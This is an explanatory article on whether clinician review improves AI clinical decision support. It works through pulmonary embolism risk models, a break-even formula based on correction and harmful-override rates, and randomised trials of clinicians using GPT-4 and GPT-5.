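# When Clinician Oversight Adds Value to AI Clinical Decision Support

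## What clinician oversight is and what counts as added value

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Older systems apply fixed scoring rules, while newer ones use machine learning, which derives rules from past cases, or large language models, which generate text in response to text. These systems suggest diagnoses, tests and treatments, and a clinician usually decides whether to follow the suggestions. Hospitals and regulators tend to treat that decision as the safeguard.

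How well clinician oversight works as a safeguard depends on what the clinician does with the AI's suggestion. She can catch a mistake, let it through, or overturn correct advice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says clinicians are shifting from decision-makers to reviewers, who act as the "final filter" on the software's output. It adds that this arrangement assumes people review well and consistently, which they do not always do.

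### A suspected pulmonary embolism

A 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, shortness of breath and a fast pulse. She may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can kill quickly, or she may have one of many other conditions. A CT scan with injected contrast dye will usually settle the question, but the doctor has to decide whether to order one because the scan itself can cause harm. *A Computerized Method for Measuring Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography Yield* (Richardson, Solomon and colleagues, 2018) cites a 14% risk of kidney injury from the dye and a lifetime cancer risk of up to 2.76% from the radiation.

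*Machine learning improves prediction of pulmonary thromboembolism* (Yoon, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this decision, built from the records of 2,525 patients at one Korean hospital. The system estimates the probability of an embolism from vital signs, medical history, a few symptoms and blood results, including D-dimer, a substance that rises when the body breaks down clots. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.81 (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). The revised Geneva score, a points rule that doctors can work out by hand, reached 0.62 on the same patients.

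To turn a predicted probability into a decision, somebody has to choose the cut-off below which a patient goes without a scan. Yoon and colleagues retrospectively applied several cut-offs to 500 patients, 112 of whom had an embolism. A cut-off of 3.6% would have spared 15 people the scan and missed no emboli. At 5.9% it would have spared 74 and missed 5 emboli, and at 9.5% it would have spared 166 and missed 11. Statistics alone can't settle which cut-off is right, because that depends on how many missed clots a given number of avoided scans is worth. Whoever sets the cut-off makes that judgement, and if the screen shows only "scan not indicated", the doctor at the bedside never sees it. For roughly this reason, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, think "decision support" is a misnomer for much of this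 software, which gives clinicians a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement.

The doctor takes the history that the system relies on, reads the system's output, decides whether to order the scan, and treats what the scan finds. Oversight usually refers to the second and third of these steps.

### Forms of oversight

Oversight is any arrangement in which a clinician can check, change or stop what the system recommends. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which someone must be explicitly assigned the task, monitor the system, and be able to intervene. A doctor who happens to glance at a risk score would not qualify. The paper also describes three levels of what oversight can achieve. At the lowest, a human takes over when the system fails; at the next, a human spots and overrides its errors; at the highest, the human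 and system together do better than either would alone.

The most familiar form of oversight is review before acting, which engineers call "human in the loop". The software drafts an order for a scan, for example, and nothing happens until the doctor agrees. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the human in this position a gate, because no decision is issued without her. This arrangement doesn't ensure careful review, since a tired doctor can approve a draft with a click. Nor does it require the doctor to be present while the software is working. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system takes the patient's history and a physician later edits and authorises the advice. The paper calls this oversight "asynchronous", but it is still review before acting, because the patient receives no diagnosis or plan until a physician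 has taken charge of the case.

A hospital can still require a doctor's approval but change how she reaches her judgement. For example, she could write down her own estimate before seeing the system's, and someone could then look into the disagreements. Baum and Laux distinguish judgements a person forms independently of the system from those she forms through it, because her value as a check often depends on which kind she makes. Their example of an independent judgement is a radiologist reviewing a mammogram on which software has flagged likely abnormalities. That seems a poor example, because a radiologist who has seen the flags can no longer judge the image independently of them.

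When sign-off comes after the system has acted, the software orders the scan itself and a doctor checks the order later. Baum and Laux call the human in this role a switch, meaning that the process runs without her but she can redirect it ("human on the loop"). What she can still change depends on when she reviews the order. She can cancel a scan that is forty minutes away, but once the patient has received the dye, her review can only alter how the system handles later patients. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether errors in such arrangements come to light while anyone can still correct them.

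Clinicians can also review only selected cases, such as those the system marks as uncertain plus a sample of the rest. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on experience of running an AI coaching tool, argues for this approach. As a system gets more accurate, a person who must read every output drifts from judging into passively watching for rare failures, which people do badly. Clinicians should pay more attention to each case when they review fewer, well-chosen ones. The approach depends on how those cases are selected. If the system confidently scored a patient with an embolism as low risk, a clinician would see the case only if it happened to be sampled.

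The last form of oversight is monitoring over time, in which someone tracks overall results instead of reviewing each recommendation. Banerjee, Sofela and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Performance of the Pulmonary Embolism Result Forecast Model (PERFORM)*, show why a hospital would want it. They trained a pulmonary embolism model on a year of each patient's records at Stanford, and the AUC of one version fell from 0.93 at Stanford to 0.70 at Duke University's hospital. With the same 20% cut-off, that version would have missed 2 of about 200 emboli at Stanford and 15 of 39 at Duke. Banerjee and colleagues interpret their Duke results as a sign that the model generalises, but a doctor at Duke might disagree.

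Aggregate measures can also mislead. The share of scans that find a clot can rise because doctors order fewer unnecessary scans, or because they scan only the most obvious cases and send home other patients who have emboli. The measure misses those patients because they have no scan result to count. Poursoltan and colleagues describe a related problem. If a system flags patients who are about to deteriorate and staff treat them in time, those patients do well, and the system's predictions look worse than before.

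### Two questions that need three arms

To test whether clinician oversight adds value, a study needs three arms. Unaided clinicians decide without the AI system but with their usual reference sources. Assisted clinicians see the system's recommendation and make the final decision. In the AI-alone arm, the recommendation counts as the decision.

The unaided arm is less fixed than it sounds. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* went through the records of 1,566 emergency patients who had the embolism scan in 2018 and 2019. When doctors had ordered it on a hunch, 15% of scans found a clot. The figure was 26% for the revised Geneva score, and 13% when doctors bypassed that score's steps. A new system will look better against the hunch than against a rule that doctors apply properly. (Courts have a baseline of their own, the standard of care, meaning the level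 of care that a reasonably competent professional would give.)

Write U, A and S for the share of right decisions by unaided clinicians, assisted clinicians and the system alone. "Does the AI help the clinician?" asks whether A is greater than U, and the name for a yes is augmentation. "Does the clinician help the AI?" asks whether A is greater than S. Complementarity requires both, so that A exceeds the larger of U and S. Some invented numbers, as right decisions per 100 patients:

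| | Unaided (U) | AI alone (S) | Assisted (A) | Does the AI help the clinician? | Does the clinician help the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 70 | 85 | 80 | Yes, 10 more right | No, 5 fewer right |
| Weak system | 85 | 70 | 80 | No, 5 fewer right | Yes, 10 more right |
| Different mistakes | 75 | 78 | 84 | Yes, 9 more right | Yes, 6 more right |

Only the bottom row shows complementarity. The pattern in the top row occurs in real studies. In *RareLens* (2026), which tested a language model for rare diseases, the model's help substantially improved physicians' performance, but they still did worse than the model alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools such comparisons across many fields besides medicine and finds the same pattern. People with AI outperform people without it by about half a standard deviation, but they trail the better of the person or the AI alone by about a third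 of a standard deviation. The first average is based on 1,955 measured effects, and the second on only 171 because few of the comparisons included an AI-alone arm.

Some researchers would deliberately leave out the AI-alone arm. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, and that contests between AI and physicians encourage a misleading story about replacement. Comparing physicians with and without AI is a reasonable way for a hospital to decide whether to buy a system that it will never let make decisions alone. But this comparison can't show whether the clinician's review improves or worsens the AI's decisions, because that requires testing the AI alone.

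The gap between A and S comes from overrides, the decisions in which a clinician departs from the recommendation. In the table's top row, the system is wrong about 15 patients and right about 85. Suppose clinicians correct 5 of the 15 wrong recommendations but replace 10 of the 85 right ones with wrong decisions. The correction rate, the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians replace with right decisions, is then 33%. The harmful override rate, the share of right recommendations that they replace with wrong decisions, is about 12%. Review lowers the number of right decisions from 85 to 80 (85 + 5 − 10), even though the correction rate is higher than the harmful override rate, because the system makes many more right recommendations than wrong ones. Whether review adds value therefore depends on how often the system is right as well as on both rates.

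Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and automation bias is the tendency that produces it. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. Counting how often clinicians agree with the system doesn't measure either one, because, as Poursoltan and colleagues point out, high agreement may mean a good system or a careless reviewer. They also cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the software and the staff. A study of overrides therefore needs a correct answer established independently of the clinician.

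### Value besides accuracy

Accuracy counts a missed embolism and a needless scan as equal errors, although patients would not consider them equally serious. Harm avoided is therefore a separate measure, and it can improve while accuracy stays the same. A system that misses five fewer emboli and orders five more needless scans makes the same number of errors as before, but they are less serious overall.

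Reviewing AI recommendations also takes time. *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* cites studies in which a rule built into the electronic record raised the share of scans that found a clot by 30% to 98%, but it reports that physicians differ in how far they accept such tools because they find them time-consuming. If checking a recommendation takes as long as working up the case from scratch, the assisted clinician must make better decisions to justify the effort.

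Sokol and colleagues count consistency as a benefit, by which they mean removing the noise that leads doctors to treat similar cases differently. Software isn't automatically consistent. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, to rate embolism risk in 384 invented patients twice, using identical questions. About a quarter of the patients changed risk category. Even a perfectly consistent system would miss the same kind of patient every time if it had one bad cut-off.

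*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* reports an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. Patient acceptance is a reason to provide oversight, but it is not evidence that oversight catches errors. According to the same article, oversight is more than nominal only if, among other conditions, the clinician can inspect the underlying clinical information and has the time and authority to reject the output.

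Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to the format of most experiments. Typically a clinician reads a case, perhaps gives a first opinion, sees the AI's prediction and gives a final answer. The researchers then score trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. All four measures are based on the assumption that the user either accepts or rejects the whole output, but in practice people use parts of it. A doctor who sees a middling embolism score might order an ultrasound of the leg veins first, which neither accepts nor rejects the score. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the similar point that a clinician and an AI may settle on a diagnosis that neither had proposed.

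Sivaraman and colleagues also object that the experiment gives the AI a role it may not have on the ward. A score that looks useful as a second opinion is superfluous if it appears after the doctor has placed the order. The AI's task may also be only part of the clinician's. Wrong advice that "misleads" someone in a study might therefore prompt a further test in a hospital that helps the patient. Some uses have little to do with the decision, such as showing an explanation to a patient or a colleague.

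The position paper by Sivaraman and colleagues shows that second-opinion accuracy is a narrow measure, but not how often relying on it leads to the wrong conclusion. The point about roles seems the hardest to answer. If results for an AI that acts as a colleague don't carry over to one that acts as an alarm, then an average over both doesn't describe either. The appeal to unexpected value is weaker as it stands, because people can claim such value for almost any tool until somebody says in advance what to measure. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep the usual measures but take them in realistic conditions, for instance by having radiologists write a diagnosis in free text as they would for a real patient.

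### What a written case can show

Much of the evidence on AI-assisted clinicians comes from vignettes, written patient cases that test decisions outside real care. Researchers can give every study arm the same patients, and they know the right answer. They can also plant wrong advice to see who follows it, which would be unethical with real patients. Vignettes may be the cleanest way to answer the narrow question of what clinicians decide when given particular facts and a particular recommendation.

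But whoever writes a vignette has already done part of the work by choosing which facts matter and how to phrase them, and the phrasing can change the result. Heston and Hwang described the same invented patients in two ways. Of the patients at high risk by the revised Geneva score, the language model rated 24.2% as low risk when the text listed every finding as present or absent. It rated only 1.4% as low risk when the text listed just the findings that were present and stated that anything unlisted was absent. They tested the second wording only after seeing the first results, so they treat the comparison as exploratory.

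The reference standard can also be unreliable. Heston and Hwang measured agreement with the revised Geneva score and state that they did not assess diagnostic accuracy or patient outcomes. That score had an AUC of 0.62 among Yoon and colleagues' patients, so a model that disagrees with it could be wrong or could be right. The vignettes also don't reflect the mix of patients that clinicians see. The 384 simulated patients cover every possible combination of findings once, so 217 of them count as high risk.

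Several more steps separate a better vignette score from a healthier patient. The clinician has to reach the same answer when she is busy and half the blood results are still pending. The answer has to change what she does, and the change has to help the patient. Finding one more embolism, for example, helps only if treating it does more good than harm. Yoon and colleagues replayed old records of real patients with real scan results, but no doctor saw the score and no patient's care changed. The same is true of silent deployment, in which a hospital runs the system without showing anyone its output. Poursoltan and colleagues argue that once the output starts to drive care, only a comparison that can separate cause from coincidence, preferably a randomised one, will show whether patients benefit.

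## When review can improve on the system's own decisions

A clinician who approves every recommendation does not change the system's accuracy, even if she reads each one carefully. If she overrides some of them, the resulting accuracy depends on the system's own accuracy, her correction rate and her harmful override rate. A short formula combines these three rates.

### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the system's accuracy (the S of the earlier table), *c* the correction rate and *h* the harmful override rate. The clinician ends up right if the system was right and she left its answer alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of cases. She also ends up right if the system was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*c*. Her accuracy as an assisted clinician, T, is the sum:

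T = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review beats AI alone when T is greater than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*c* > *ah*, meaning that corrections must outnumber harmful overrides. Dividing through gives the break-even rule:

*c*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the system is right. A system that is right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1, so its reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one. Here are some invented reviewers, with 1,000 cases each:

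| System right | *c* | *h* | Corrections | Harmful overrides | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 40% | 3% | 40 | 27 | 913 |
| 900 | 40% | 6% | 40 | 54 | 886 |
| 970 | 40% | 3% | 12 | 29 | 953 |

In the top two rows, a difference of three percentage points in *h* decides whether review helps. In the bottom row the reviewer is as good as in the top row, but the hospital has bought a better system. She now has only 30 errors to catch and 970 right answers she could wrongly change, and her review lowers the number of right answers by 17. To break even with *h* at 3%, she would have to correct 97% of the system's errors. A reviewer improves accuracy only when the system's own accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *h*), which for her is 93%. Patients still benefit from the upgrade, since the number of right answers after review rises from 913 to 953, but on accuracy alone the hospital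 would now do better without her review.

When the decision is yes or no, such as whether to order a scan, every override either corrects an error or introduces one. Review then helps if more than half of the overrides are correct. In the table, the shares of correct overrides are 60%, 43% and 29%.

A clinician who ignores the system is as accurate as an unaided clinician, and the formula gives the same result. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases, regardless of whether the system is right. She then corrects 80% of the system's errors and replaces 20% of its right answers with wrong ones. If the system is right in 90% of cases, T is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. Her correction rate is twice that of the reviewers in the table, but she still does worse than either of them. A high correction rate is therefore not very informative without the harmful override rate.

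Clinicians using a decision support system can outperform unaided clinicians much more easily than they can outperform the system alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person whose adviser is more accurate than she is can improve by always following the advice, which raises the question of why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, she is involved at all.

### The rule applied to seven clinical studies

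Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of the break-even rule. If the AI is more accurate than the human, and the human never departs from an answer on which the two agree, then complementarity occurs exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones. They also collected counts from seven studies in which clinicians read stored images, heart traces or video clips, gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The counts are detailed enough to work out *c* and *h*:

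| Task | Unaided | AI alone | Assisted | *c* | *h* | *c*/*h* | Needed: *a*/(1 − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
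| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |

Clinician review improved on the AI's decisions in the three studies where unaided clinicians were already at least as accurate as the AI. Endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions improved the AI's results by seven points, although they corrected well under half of its errors, because they rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Radiologists reading knee MRIs corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but still made its results worse overall.

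Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from stepping in, but their own counts don't fit that description well. In the knee study, clinicians gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but they kept a wrong diagnosis against the AI's right one 238 times. The other three failures show a similar pattern. These clinicians stepped in too often, or at the wrong moments. The results also come from reading studies, and only the spinal and colorectal studies used a real AI system. The others used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a product a hospital would buy.

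### Errors the clinician would not have made

A clinician can seldom correct an error that she would have made herself. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor is right in 800. If their errors are unrelated, she knows the answer in about 80 of the 100 cases that the system gets wrong, so always choosing the better of the two answers would get about 980 cases right. If both struggle with the same patients, she might know the answer in only 30 of those 100 cases, which would lower the maximum to 930.

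Review can correct the system only when the system is wrong and the reviewer is right, and such cases can be rare. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which did not study clinicians, found the AI wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items. Simply combining the human and AI judgements gained 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the errors of people and neural networks overlap. They had 145 people and five networks sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined their answers in pairs. The correlation between a person and a network was around 0.4, against about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Mixed pairs usually did better than two people or two networks,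 even when one member was weaker than the other. This held only when the difference in accuracy fell within what they call a "relatively narrow band." If one member is far enough behind in accuracy, two of the stronger kind do better than a mixed pair, even when there is no correlation between the mixed pair's members.

A statistical model trained on photographs with known answers did the merging. The results therefore show how much useful information there is to combine, but a doctor may extract much less of it. Seeing the AI's recommendation can also reduce the amount available. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), another non-clinical study, reports that people's errors resemble the AI's more closely once they have its help. A hospital that estimates *c* from how doctors perform without the system will probably set it too high.

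Some arguments for oversight account for neither problem. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the two error rates. A human who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time would both fail in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of cases, which makes the pair 92% reliable. In the formula, this sets *c* at 80% and *h* at zero. That might suit a search for hazards in which either party can raise the alarm and false alarms do no harm, but diagnosis is rarely like that. If the human also changes 10% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, the pair's accuracy falls to 86%.

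### Information the system lacks

Clinicians and the system can make different errors, one reason being that they have different information. A doctor treating a suspected embolism may notice a swollen calf, or hear from the patient that the breathlessness began months ago, when neither fact is in the record. A system that uses only the record will lack those facts however much it is improved.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for information that doctors have and a risk score lacks, using the records of 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine inputs to indicate which of these patients will need hospital treatment. The study compared patients who had the same score. If doctors knew nothing beyond the score, their decisions about which of these patients to admit would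 be unrelated to who later came to harm. The decisions did predict harm at most values of the score, including just above and below the recommended cut-off for admission. An earlier analysis of the same problem, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), concluded that the score was arguably better than the doctors' decisions overall. So a clinician who is less accurate than a system can still know things that would improve it.

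The analysis used data from real patients, but it was retrospective and did not test doctors working with AI assistance. It provides evidence that doctors have extra information, but does not show that their overrides would be right. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that past decisions can determine which outcomes are observed.

Patients' wishes are a different kind of missing information because they can change which decision is right. A scan may be right for most people with a given set of findings but wrong for a patient who understands the risk and doesn't want the scan. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes the clinician's task as interpreting outputs for each patient's "clinical, cultural, and moral reality". A study that scores every decision against a scan result or an expert diagnosis would count some overrides that respect a patient's wishes as harmful.

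When the clinician and the system instead rely on the same evidence, their agreement can make the clinician overconfident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone puts the probability of disease at 6.5%. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if both flags come from the same smudge on an X-ray, the second adds almost nothing, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will greatly overestimate the probability of disease.

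Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and build a model around it. In the model, the evidence about a patient consists of many small clues, some available to the clinician and some to the system, and the overlap is the share of the system's clues that the clinician already has. When the overlap is above one half, a weak system makes the clinician worse than she was unaided, because double counting harms her judgment more than the few new clues improve it. A stronger system helps her, but if it keeps improving while she keeps double counting, AI alone eventually does better than she does with its help. With an overlap of 45% and the paper's other plotted settings, this happens once the system's evidence is about one and a half times as precise as hers. A clinician who allowed for the overlap perfectly would never do worse than the system, since she would have all of its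 evidence as well as her own.

The paper concludes that AI alone is "ultimately unavoidable" if people don't learn to use these systems better. That seems too strong even within the paper's own model, where a system can use only the clues available to it. If much of the clinician's evidence comes from examining the patient, the system can run out of clues before it outperforms her.

### Knowing when to override

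A clinician who makes different errors from the system, or has extra information, can improve on its decisions only if she recognises when it is wrong. The reviewer in the top row of the first table overrides the system 67 times in 1,000 cases, and 40 of those overrides are right. If she chose the same number of cases to override at random, about 7 overrides would be right and 60 wrong, and the total number of correct decisions would fall from 913 to about 846. Telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not help her recognise which decisions to override.

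Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two kinds of failure using cases in which the human's own answer and the AI's differ. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks the one with the higher expected score each time. The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. Guo and colleagues call the shortfall from siding with the AI too often or too rarely reliance loss, and the shortfall from siding with it the right number of times but in the wrong cases discrimination loss. Telling clinicians how accurate the system is overall may help a hospital reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires something that helps them tell one case from another.

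Published measures of reliance don't always convert into *c* and *h*. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one that gives how often people switch to the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one. In the knee MRI study, radiologists switched in 16% of such cases, but they ended up with the right answer in 80% of all the cases where the AI was right.

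People seem to be poor at this kind of discrimination. For a non-medical task, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) estimated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information, unaided people's decisions about 15%, and AI-assisted people's decisions about 30%. The people and the AI relied on different features, so combining their judgments could have helped, but the assisted decisions left out most of the AI's useful information.

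Confidence ratings can help to show whose answer to follow. When Steyvers and colleagues merged people's answers with an AI's without using confidence ratings, 63.6% of the results for the most distorted photographs were right. Adding the person's rating of low, medium or high confidence raised that to 68.6%. The gain was under one percentage point for the least distorted photographs. Their model had learned from past cases how much weight to give each rating. Without that knowledge, confidence is a less reliable guide. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no fixed rule for merging two parties' probabilities is reliable in every situation unless it essentially always follows the same party. The theorem allows an exception for obvious cases, but a very confident prediction doesn't count as obvious. To do better, a clinician needs to know something about how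 their own errors relate to the system's, such as the kinds of patient for whom the system tends to fail.

### When some errors cost more than others

The break-even rule counts every error equally. To relax that, let *M* be the average harm that a correction prevents and *N* the average harm that a harmful override causes. Review then reduces total harm when (1 − *a*)*cM* > *ahN*, or

*c*/*h* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*N*/*M*)

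Review can reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy. In the earlier example, the system was right in 970 of 1,000 cases, and review produced 12 corrections and 29 harmful overrides, lowering accuracy from 97% to about 95%. But if each correction catches an embolism the system would have missed, and each harmful override is a scan the patient didn't need, the errors are not equally serious. If a missed embolism is ten times as bad as a needless scan, review prevents as much harm as 120 needless scans would cause, and adds 29. Review is worthwhile as long as a missed embolism is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless scan.

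The results of Yoon and colleagues help show whether that condition is demanding. Lowering their cut-off from 5.9% to 3.6% would have avoided 5 missed emboli but required 59 more scans. A hospital that prefers the lower cut-off is treating a missed embolism as more than ten times as bad as a needless scan. A reviewer whose overrides mostly cancelled scans would make the opposite trade-off, with fewer scans but more missed emboli. In practice clinicians both add and cancel scans, so a study has to count each type of override separately.

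A reviewer who finds 12 more emboli by ordering 41 more scans, 29 of them needless, may have achieved only what a lower cut-off for recommending a scan would. A hospital that cares more about missed emboli than needless scans can lower the system's cut-off, so the fair comparison is between the reviewer and the adjusted system. Her review adds something only if she is better than the lower cut-off at choosing which extra patients to scan.

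### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for the clinician's time. If each review takes two minutes, 1,000 reviews take 33 hours. In that time, the best reviewer in the first table gains 13 correct decisions, or one every two and a half hours. Whether that is a good use of a doctor's time depends on what else the doctor would be doing, and BMJ Future Health notes that the clinicians expected to provide this oversight are already working "at the limits of time and attention".

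It also treats *c* and *h* as fixed traits of the reviewer, when both can change with the reviewer's workload and the system itself. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as a system improves, its remaining errors become rarer, and human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. Checking an accurate system properly can therefore take more effort than checking a poor one. In the formal model of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the best amount of human effort stays the same or falls as the AI improves. That result assumes the worker knows how good the AI is, and a worker who overestimates it could reduce their effort too much.

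A less attentive reviewer can do less damage. Suppose the clinician begins to defer to the system when it reaches 97% accuracy, so that *c* drops from 40% to 20% and *h* from 3% to 1%. She now makes 6 corrections and about 10 harmful overrides per 1,000 cases. That leaves 966 cases right, compared with 953 when she was more vigilant and 970 for the system alone.

A hospital has to measure *c* and *h* again after each upgrade to know which of these situations it is in, and the measurement gets harder as the system makes fewer errors. A system that is right 97% of the time makes only 30 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases. If the clinician corrects 12 of them, her true correction rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the theory of Steyvers and colleagues takes its parameters as known, and argues that uncertainty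 can make complementarity harder to achieve.

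## Assisted clinicians compared with unaided clinicians and with AI alone

Few trials report how often clinicians correct an AI system's errors or reject its right answers. More trials compare overall results, usually on vignettes, and a handful include assisted clinicians, unaided clinicians and AI alone.

### Two trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. A random half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, as well as their usual reference sources, while the other half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave the physicians with GPT-4 a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage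 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) of −4 to 8. The trial had enough cases to detect a difference of 8 points but could easily have missed a smaller one, so GPT-4 may still have helped these physicians a little.

Goh and colleagues also ran the six vignettes through GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (interval 2 to 30). This comparison was exploratory, and the interval is wide because GPT-4 alone produced only 18 answers.

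The scores grade the whole written answer, not just whether the diagnosis was right. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The findings could earn 12 points and the final diagnosis only 2. A language model can easily fill in every part of such a form, while a physician with about nine minutes per case may leave out findings she considered. Some of GPT-4's lead could therefore come from fuller answers rather than better diagnoses, although nobody tested this. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

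Physicians using GPT-4 scored much lower than GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may be responsible, since the researchers refined theirs over several rounds and the physicians wrote theirs however they liked. The trial didn't test that explanation, and later evidence counts slightly against it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of physicians' chat logs from trial sessions. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote their own summary or ran short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

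A second trial at the same three institutions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested decisions about what to do for a patient, which often have no single right answer. In it, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five vignettes, and experts agreed beforehand on how to score the answers. Both groups again had their usual sources, and one also had GPT-4. According to Barone and colleagues, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case.

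GPT-4 seemed to help with management but not with diagnosis, and there are several possible explanations, all untested. A physician writing a plan may benefit from even an imperfect list of things to consider, whereas a list of diagnoses she has already thought of adds nothing. The extra two minutes could have been spent thinking the case through or checking what GPT-4 had written. Barone and colleagues also mention differences in the scoring and in the information available to the physicians.

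The difference between the two trials may also be due to chance. Their estimates differ by 4.5 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points. Both trials are compatible with the same modest benefit of perhaps 4 or 5 points.

### Larger gains in later trials

Benefits were larger in newer trials. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 helped 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnose difficult kidney cases. Participants could name up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 37.2% of answers without AI (interval 31.6 to 43.0) and 57.5% with it (51.3 to 63.5).

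Clinicians in the AI group answered each case on their own, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise. Their first answers were right 25.4% of the time and their final answers 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the comparison group. The AI group may have happened to include weaker diagnosticians, in which case the 20-point difference between the groups understates the benefit. Or clinicians who knew help was coming may have put less effort into their first answers, in which case the increase from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates it. The difference between the groups is the safer figure because clinicians were randomly assigned to them.

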